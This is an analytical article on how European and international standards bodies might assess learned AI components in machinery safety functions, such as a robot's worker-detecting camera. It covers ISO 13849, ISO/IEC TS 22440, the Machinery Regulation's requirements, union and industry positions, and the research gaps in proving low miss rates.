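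According to IBF Solutions, the draft of the new EN ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment for machinery, includes the report's content and addresses unintended self-developing behaviour of AI. This may help a builder identify the danger of a network failing to detect a worker, but it does not provide a method for showing that the network misses few enough people.

ISO 13849 does not fill the gap either. In an earlier article, Intertek (2025) points out that ISO 13849 and the related standard IEC 62061 were not designed for non-deterministic logic, and that both call for defined, traceable and repeatable behaviour. A frozen network is repeatable, so the difficulty lies in defining and tracing its behaviour. ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned specification on AI in functional safety, addresses AI more directly, but it is not a harmonised machinery standard.

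Existing harmonised standards also need a new citation under the Machinery Regulation. In 2024, CEN described a plan for committees to compare more than 800 standards with the new legal requirements so that the Commission could cite them again by mid-2026. The Commission can restrict a citation where a standard does not cover a requirement. A new citation of ISO 13849-1 would therefore not make it a standard for learned components.

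The European Commission asked for standards on self-evolving safety functions in January 2025 and gave the committees one year. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational safety in Europe, reported in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* in August 2026 that harmonised machinery standards addressing AI were not yet available. One year was very little time because researchers had not worked out how to show that a miss rate is low enough.

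The request also bars harmonised machinery standards from making conformity depend on a management system or on the competence of individual people. The committees can require a test record for the camera, but not that its maker run a certified quality system. The delegated act, however, must reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management. IBF Solutions says a separate standardisation request on AI in machinery is planned, which could resolve this conflict.

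### The camera's assessment in 2027

Suppose the camera's maker applies for type-examination in March 2027 and submits the specification, the hardware calculations, the assurance case and a record of 30,000 approaches without a miss. The notified body can check some of this against a standard or the legal text, but has to rely on its own judgment for the rest.

| What the assessor examines | Basis for the decision |
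|---|---|
| Random failures of the camera and its computer | Calculation under ISO 13849 |
| Code that runs the network | Software rules in ISO 13849 or IEC 61508-3 |
| Stop signal within 200 milliseconds | Timed test against the maker's specification |
| Record of safety software versions, kept for five years after each upload | Machinery Regulation, Annex III |
| Choice of postures, clothing and lighting in the test images | Judgement |
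| Similarity between the test halls and the customer's factory | Judgement |
| Acceptable number of missed workers | PL d budget if the maker claims PL d; otherwise judgement |

Based on the last row, an assessor who applies ISO 13849 would have to reject a claim of PL d, because 30,000 approaches are too few by a factor of more than 1,000.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the maker could try to show directly that the camera meets the law. Annex III states that "errors in the control system logic shall not lead to hazardous situations". If a wrong classification counts as an error in the logic, this requirement, taken literally, allows no dangerous misses. However, where the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, another clause requires the manufacturer to design the product to approach it as far as possible.

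The assessor would then have to decide how close is close enough, because the law sets no acceptable miss rate. One assessor might accept the camera because no competing network misses fewer people, while another might reject it because a laser scanner already protects workers better.

#### What the camera has to record

If frozen networks count as self-evolving, Annex III may also require the camera to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. This requirement applies to control systems designed to work with varying levels of autonomy. The text does not specify which data are enough.

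At 20 images a second, the network produces about 630 million scores a year. Stored as four-byte numbers, the scores take up only 2.5 gigabytes, but an investigator could not tell from them what was in front of the camera. Storing every image at 100 kilobytes would take about 63 terabytes. Keeping images only when the network detects someone would save space but discard the images of missed workers, which an investigator would need most. A standard could settle this fairly easily by requiring, for example, that the maker keep all the scores and enough images to reconstruct any accident.

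#### If the factory retrains the network

Suppose the factory later retrains the network with its own images, and the new version misses kneeling workers. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary, such as a guard or protective device that requires changes to the existing safety controls.

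The retraining clearly increases the risk. But if the remedy is to restore the old parameters, the factory could argue that no new protective device is necessary and that the change is therefore not substantial. The definition fits a change such as a faster motor that needs another light curtain better than it fits an altered network. An assessor could reduce the problem by making the certificate valid only for parameters with a stated checksum.

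### The unions' objection and the industry's case

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposes the move out of the AI Act. In Social Europe, it describes a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision but fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind boxes, so the driver has to brake. Nobody can find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault, because there is no record.

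The ETUC argues that the change leaves machinery without equivalent AI rules until the Commission acts, and that standards cannot create the protections missing from the law. It also fears a narrower definition of "safety component". It wants a timetable with milestones and a role for unions and safety experts in drafting the new requirements.

The fear about the definition is the weakest of these points under the current wording, since a system meant to prevent collisions has a safety purpose. The objection about the gap needs qualifying because the Digital Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in other regulated products to 2 August 2028. Machinery would therefore have had to wait even if it had stayed in Section A. But if the Commission is late, the requirements will apply automatically to those other products, while machinery will have no replacement for them.

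Even where the Machinery Regulation requires a record of safety decisions, this clause gives the driver and the safety representative in the forklift example no right to see it. The record's purpose is to show conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. The ETUC does not mention this gap, which the delegated act could close if the Commission considers their access to the record part of an equivalent level of protection.

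Manufacturers complained mainly about having to follow two laws for one machine. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy heard this concern in meetings with businesses in Belfast and says that industry has received the amendment well. A single set of requirements lets a machine builder examine the network, the safety controller and the brakes together, which makes technical sense because they share one failure budget. It would also help small and medium-sized firms, which make up about 98% of the machinery sector by the European Union's count.

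The British government also expects few machines to meet the high-risk threshold at present. That gives both sides less reason for urgency, because few manufacturers would have faced the double burden and few workers depend on such systems now. The ETUC replies that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work. The Digital Omnibus itself confirms that manufacturers can assess AI risks as part of their existing risk and quality management.

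The industry's argument therefore supports a single assessment, but it does not justify weaker requirements. EUROGIP also says the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, and that the result depends on what the Commission puts into the delegated acts. For the camera, the Commission could copy the AI Act's requirement for an appropriate level of accuracy, but the assessor would then have to make the same judgement as in 2027. It could also require the maker to state an upper limit on missed approaches and the evidence for it, which an assessor can check with existing statistical methods.

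## Deciding what to standardise now

In 2027, the assessor of the robot's camera will have to rely on judgement wherever committees have written no rule. Committees don't have to wait for researchers to settle every question, because they can limit the damage if a rule turns out to be wrong. They can exclude the hardest cases, as the draft of IEC 61508 does with Class III software. They can require a written argument instead of a number, as ISO/PAS 8800 does. They can also publish a less binding document first and a more binding one later, as they have chosen to do for AI in functional safety.

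### From TR 5469 to TS 22440

TR 5469 describes AI methods and safeguards but contains no requirements. Two years before it came out, Simkin (2021) listed it as a document that would continue as a technical specification, which can contain requirements. Simkin also expected ISO/PAS 8800 by March 2024, but ISO published it that December.

BSI's *PNW TS 65A-1100 ED1* originally proposed the specification as a single document containing both requirements and guidance. The proposal argues that industries find it difficult to adopt AI because the general functional safety standards do not cover it comprehensively. On 6 May 2024, ISO/IEC deleted this project and registered separate projects for the requirements and the guidance. The specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, now has three parts.

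| Part | Content | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements | ISO/IEC registered the project in May 2024 and still listed it at that stage in January 2025 |
| 2 | Guidance | ISO/IEC lists the same dates as for Part 1 |
| 3 | Examples of application | ISO/IEC closed comments on the committee draft on 11 April 2026 |

National members comment on a committee draft while the text can still change a great deal. The committee then revises it, and two-thirds of the members voting must approve it before publication.

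According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, a joint working group of members from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety is writing the series. This is sensible because the National Academies found that the two fields differ in their methods, standards and culture.

The parts differ in how binding their text is, not in subject. According to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems Part 3*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the examples cover terminology, properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures. DIN lists the same subjects for the requirements and the guidance. All three parts apply to AI inside a safety function, to conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and to AI that helps engineers develop safety functions.

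A maker who claims conformity will have to meet Part 1 together with a functional safety standard such as IEC 61508. For the robot's camera, Part 1 might require the maker to set and justify a limit on missed approaches. Part 2 might explain how to derive this limit from PL d, and Part 3 might give a worked example for a similar sensor.

Separate parts make it harder to mistake advice for an obligation, and they let the committee replace an outdated example without reopening the requirements. However, makers may copy the number in an example. If Part 3 used a limit of one miss in 10,000 approaches for a slow conveyor belt, the maker of a camera for a fast robot arm might adopt the same limit, and a hurried assessor might accept it.

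The timing also matters for IEC 61508, whose draft third edition relies on TS 22440 for Class II software. If the new edition is published before TS 22440, suppliers of Class II software will have a standard that refers to unpublished requirements.

### Standards for the AI Act

A machinery maker can also look to the AI Act's harmonised standards, because complying with them can count under machinery law too. A joint committee of CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, is writing them. EN 18286, the quality management standard, gives the camera's maker no presumption of conformity for training data, accuracy or robustness.

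In the meantime, the maker can voluntarily use international standards on AI. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a survey from April 2025, lists many of them and their status at the time.

| Document | Subject | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5338 | Life cycle processes for AI systems | Published |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality characteristics of AI systems | Published |
| ISO/IEC TS 25058 | Guidance for evaluating these characteristics | Published |
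| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability of automated AI systems | Published |
| ISO/IEC TS 17847 | Verification and validation analysis | In development |
| ISO/IEC TR 42106 | Benchmarking of quality characteristics | In development |
| ISO/IEC TR 42103 | Synthetic data | In development |

Committees finished documents on processes and vocabulary sooner than those on verification, benchmarking and synthetic data, which depend more on unsettled research. The published documents help a maker organise the work and name what it measures, but they don't tell an assessor whether 30,000 approaches without a miss are enough. They also give no presumption of conformity unless the EU cites a European version.

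### KAN's case for generic standards first

KAN's *Standardization of AI* (2025) sets out a joint position of German employers, employees, accident insurers, and federal and state governments. They want committees for individual sectors, such as machinery, to wait for the generic AI standards instead of writing their own AI requirements, and to refer to those standards wherever possible.

The advantage is consistency. If the committee for presses and the committee for robots each defined robustness differently, a maker selling the same camera to both industries would have to test it twice. The National Academies also say it is essential to harmonise general AI standards with those for individual sectors.

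But the European Commission had asked for machinery standards on self-evolving safety functions by January 2026, and the comment period for the examples in TS 22440 closed almost three months later. A committee that followed KAN's advice could hardly have met the deadline. Generic standards also cannot contain everything a machinery committee knows. They can define a miss and give a method for calculating a limit, but people who know packing stations have to point out that workers lean into crates. Machinery committees could collect such situations now and leave the definitions and calculations to the generic standards.

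KAN also wants AI systems to provide the level of protection that existing functional safety standards require. A camera for a PL d function would therefore have to meet the PL d requirements even if its miss rate is hard to measure. KAN acknowledges that established methods cannot yet describe and evaluate every kind of AI, and wants people to determine case by case how far these methods help.

These two demands are compatible only if a product can be found not to qualify. Case-by-case judgement can also lead assessors to different conclusions from the same evidence, as happened with the two assessors who scored security controls.

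KAN's strictest demand is that, where AI performs a safety function, someone must be able to demonstrate that its wrong decisions cannot make the whole system behave unsafely. A builder can demonstrate this for a learned planner with a braking supervisor. If the camera's network wrongly decides that nobody is in the zone, however, the arm keeps moving, so the builder would need another safeguard that stops it. Taken literally, the demand rules out a network as the only protection, however rarely it misses someone.

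KAN also wants the system to switch to a safe state if the overall risk becomes too high during operation. The camera can do this when a light sensor detects darkness, but not when the network fails to detect a worker and assigns high confidence to that result.

For risk management, KAN prefers the approach of EN ISO 12100, the machinery standard on risk assessment, to that of ISO 31000, which covers risks to organisations. An organisation may take a risk in the hope of a gain, but a worker in the path of a machine's arm can only be harmed. This is a good reason not to treat a certificate for a company's risk management as evidence about the safety of its camera.

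### One incident per 10,000 hours

A new project for cars aims to set the numbers that other committees have avoided. According to a report in Chinese state media, *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026), China's standards administration has approved the start of work on an international standard. Experts from China and the United States jointly lead the work, and experts from Germany, France and Japan are taking part. The standard still needs the votes of other countries.

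Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, says the project will turn general safety principles into measurable ones. Li describes a maximum of one incident per 10,000 operating hours as a well-known key figure for autonomous driving. The experts are to divide this figure among the AI subsystems for different driving scenarios. They also plan requirements for system architecture, model design, hardware and datasets.

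王 gives no source for the figure and does not define an incident. One in 10,000 hours would be very good for needless stops, but if incidents are crashes with injuries, a fleet of a million cars that each drive an hour a day would have 100 a day. At 100 km/h, the figure equals one incident per million kilometres. The Qualcomm paper on motorway driving uses the same target, but only as an illustration, so the match does not support 王's figure.

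To justify the limit, the committee would need records of how often human drivers cause the same kind of incident on the same kinds of road. Without them, it could not tell whether a car that meets the limit is safer than the drivers it replaces. It would also need to decide how severe an incident may be, since a single rate counts a scratched bumper and a pedestrian's death equally.

Showing that a whole car meets the limit is far easier than showing that a system meets PL d. The 3/*T* rule requires 30,000 hours without an incident, which 100 cars driving ten hours a day complete in a month, compared with three million hours for PL d.

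Dividing the allowed incident rate among subsystems makes testing harder. If ten AI subsystems have equal shares, each may cause one incident per 100,000 hours. Showing that a subsystem meets this limit takes 300,000 hours of driving in which it causes no incident. The same driving can test all ten if engineers can tell which subsystem caused each incident.

Suppose that snow at night makes up 1% of driving time, and that each subsystem may use 1% of its share there. Each subsystem may then cause one incident per 100,000 hours of snowy nights, and the test takes 300,000 hours in those conditions. Cars in ordinary use would have to drive 30 million hours to encounter that many. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would take more than eight years, and their makers would have updated the software many times by then.

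The experts could test each scenario in simulation, but they would need evidence that the simulator reproduces rare failures. They would also need to know how often an error in one subsystem causes an incident, since another sensor may catch the error. The figure is therefore a reasonable starting point for a calculation, but the project still has to provide evidence linking it to individual networks.

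### The research agenda of the National Academies

The National Academies' report concentrates on the missing research. Its summary contrasts an accuracy of 97.0% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ expected of safety-critical systems. George Pappas, the committee's chair, makes a similar comparison in the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*.

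This contrast is imprecise. The 97.0% comes from a 2019 paper and counts a photo as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. An error rate of 10⁻⁹ is also ambiguous unless it is given per image, per demand or per hour, and many machines can tolerate a higher rate. The robot's network is allowed to miss 9 × 10⁻⁸ of approaches. An error rate of 3% is about 330,000 times that limit, whereas it is 30 million times 10⁻⁹. Even the smaller gap supports the National Academies' conclusion that better networks alone will not be enough and that engineers have to add other safeguards.

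The National Academies name ten research gaps. For each gap, the right-hand column below gives an example of what progress could settle for the robot's camera.

| Research needed | Question it could settle for the camera |
|---|---|
| Tools for specifying and collecting data | Which variations must the images cover? |
| Public benchmark datasets for safety-critical tasks | How do two cameras compare on the same approaches? |
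| Learning methods for changing conditions | Does the miss rate stay low when more people crouch? |
| Ways to prevent or detect learned shortcuts | Does the network depend on seeing heads? |
| Explanations that need less manual work | Which training images contributed to a miss? |
| Representing uncertainty in complex predictions | How should the camera express doubt about several people's positions? |
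| Calibrating this uncertainty | How often are those positions wrong? |
| Verification of larger networks, and new approaches to it | Does a proof cover dust and unusual postures? |
| Evaluation of whole systems throughout their life | How often does the complete stop function fail, also after updates? |
| Metrics for particular tasks and situations | Which numbers belong in the test report? |

The proposal for benchmarks is the most specific. Each dataset would divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Developers would have to keep the risk, the product of harm and probability, below a limit across a whole range of scenario frequencies. In the earlier example, a network missed about 2 people in a million when few of them crouched and 51 in a million when more did. With a limit of 10 in a million, the network would pass an ordinary test under the first condition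 but fail a benchmark that covers both.

Such a benchmark would suit a standard well because it protects workers against changes that nobody at the factory notices. The National Academies warn that a single model designed to withstand every change can be very conservative, which would mean many needless stops for the camera. They suggest combining several models or switching between them as conditions change.

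They describe research as furthest behind in evaluating whole systems in use. Researchers mostly measure a model's accuracy on its own task, and hardly anyone has studied how a system recovers from unexpected conditions. Testing the robot's network alone leaves out signal delays, controller errors and the behaviour of workers who have learned to expect the robot to stop.

Some of the agenda is out of date because it reflects knowledge at the end of 2024. It lists large image networks such as VGGNet-16 as a challenge for verifiers, but the 2026 competition already included that network. The agenda also includes the questions of whether engineers can bound how far conditions will change, or estimate how many kinds of object are missing from the training data. A committee would need these answers before it could require proof that a dataset is complete.

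For now, the National Academies recommend guidance documents and regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test a product under supervision before a wider release. They also want manufacturers to demonstrate sufficient safety before broad use, so that regulators no longer wait for accidents. Because so many methods are missing, manufacturers can do this today mainly by relying on conventional safeguards. The Academies also call for an independent body to analyse incidents and near misses. A sector committee would be able to use that body's records to identify situations to add to the camera's tests.

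### When a rule comes too early

A premature rule does the most harm in a harmonised standard. Suppose a committee had required test images to activate 90% of a network's neurons, and the EU had cited the standard in support of a legal requirement. Authorities would have to presume that a camera tested to 90% coverage meets that requirement, although nobody knows how coverage relates to how often a camera fails to detect workers. They could still act against a dangerous camera, but they would need evidence of the danger, which takes a long time to collect when misses are rare.

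Correcting the rule would also take time. If makers sold factories 2,000 cameras a year under a faulty rule, a three-year transition like the one for ISO 13849-1 would let them sell another 6,000 after the committee had recognised the mistake.

This argument is strong against pass marks based on unproven measures, but weaker against other requirements. Requiring the maker to report the number of test approaches does not amount to declaring any camera safe. The argument also applies less to a technical specification such as TS 22440, because it gives no presumption of conformity. Courts may still treat it as good practice, as Ladkin warned about informative documents, so choosing a technical specification reduces the danger but does not remove it.

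### When a rule comes too late

Delaying standards does not keep learned components out of machines. The Machinery Regulation will apply in January 2027 whether or not the standards are ready, and notified bodies will have to decide on the applications they receive. In 2022, Egawa and Mariani already described guidance on specifying, designing and verifying safe AI systems as limited.

Without a common basis for assessing AI, each authority has to work out its own. *Einsatz und Qualifizierung von Methoden der künstlichen Intelligenz in kerntechnischen Anlagen* (Gebhardt, Mbonjo and Shvab, 2024), a study for the German government, examined ways of qualifying AI for nuclear facilities, partly because operators might apply for licences to use it. It also examined how far existing requirements for control software carry over to AI, much as TR 5469 does for IEC 61508. A ministry can pay for such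 a study, but a small notified body that receives one application for a camera probably cannot.

Makers can also take advantage of differences between assessors. Suppose each of 20 notified bodies has an independent 10% chance of accepting a camera with weak evidence. The chance that at least one would accept it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Under the Machinery Regulation, applicants for type-examination must declare that they have not submitted the same application to another body, but they can still consult several bodies before applying. A shared minimum for the test record would reduce this problem, even if assessors still made the final judgement.

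### How software entered the standards

Committees faced a similar choice over conventional software. When IEC published the first edition of IEC 61508-3 in 1998, it listed software techniques but gave no formula to convert them into failures per hour, and nobody has found a general one since. The lists still gave developers and assessors a common basis, and programmable safety controllers are now ordinary products.

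The same standard also shows how long an early rule can last, since engineers still cite its entry on AI for fault correction as general advice against AI. A committee that names a technique should therefore explain why and set a date for reviewing the rule.

The precedent supports early rules on records, version control and the code that runs the network, but not equally early pass marks for trained parameters. A reviewer can compare ordinary code with its specification and correct a faulty line, so it was plausible that more reviews would mean fewer mistakes. The same reasoning applies to those early rules, but there is no comparable reason to expect a network with higher neuron coverage or more convincing saliency maps to miss fewer people.

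IEC TS 62998-1, the specification for sensors that protect people, is a more cautious model. Makers had seven years to try out its requirements while IEC worked towards a full standard, but meeting them gave no presumption of conformity.

The committee for TS 22440 could sort its material by how much harm a mistake would do. If makers must report an upper limit on missed approaches and the committee later finds a better measure, they will have done some unnecessary testing. If a pass mark proves too lenient, people will already be working beside robots that fail to detect them. Reporting duties can therefore go into Part 1 early, while pass marks for unproven measures belong in Part 2 at most. ISO reviews technical specifications within three years, and the committee could prepare by stating, next to each piece of guidance, which research result would justify making it a requirement.
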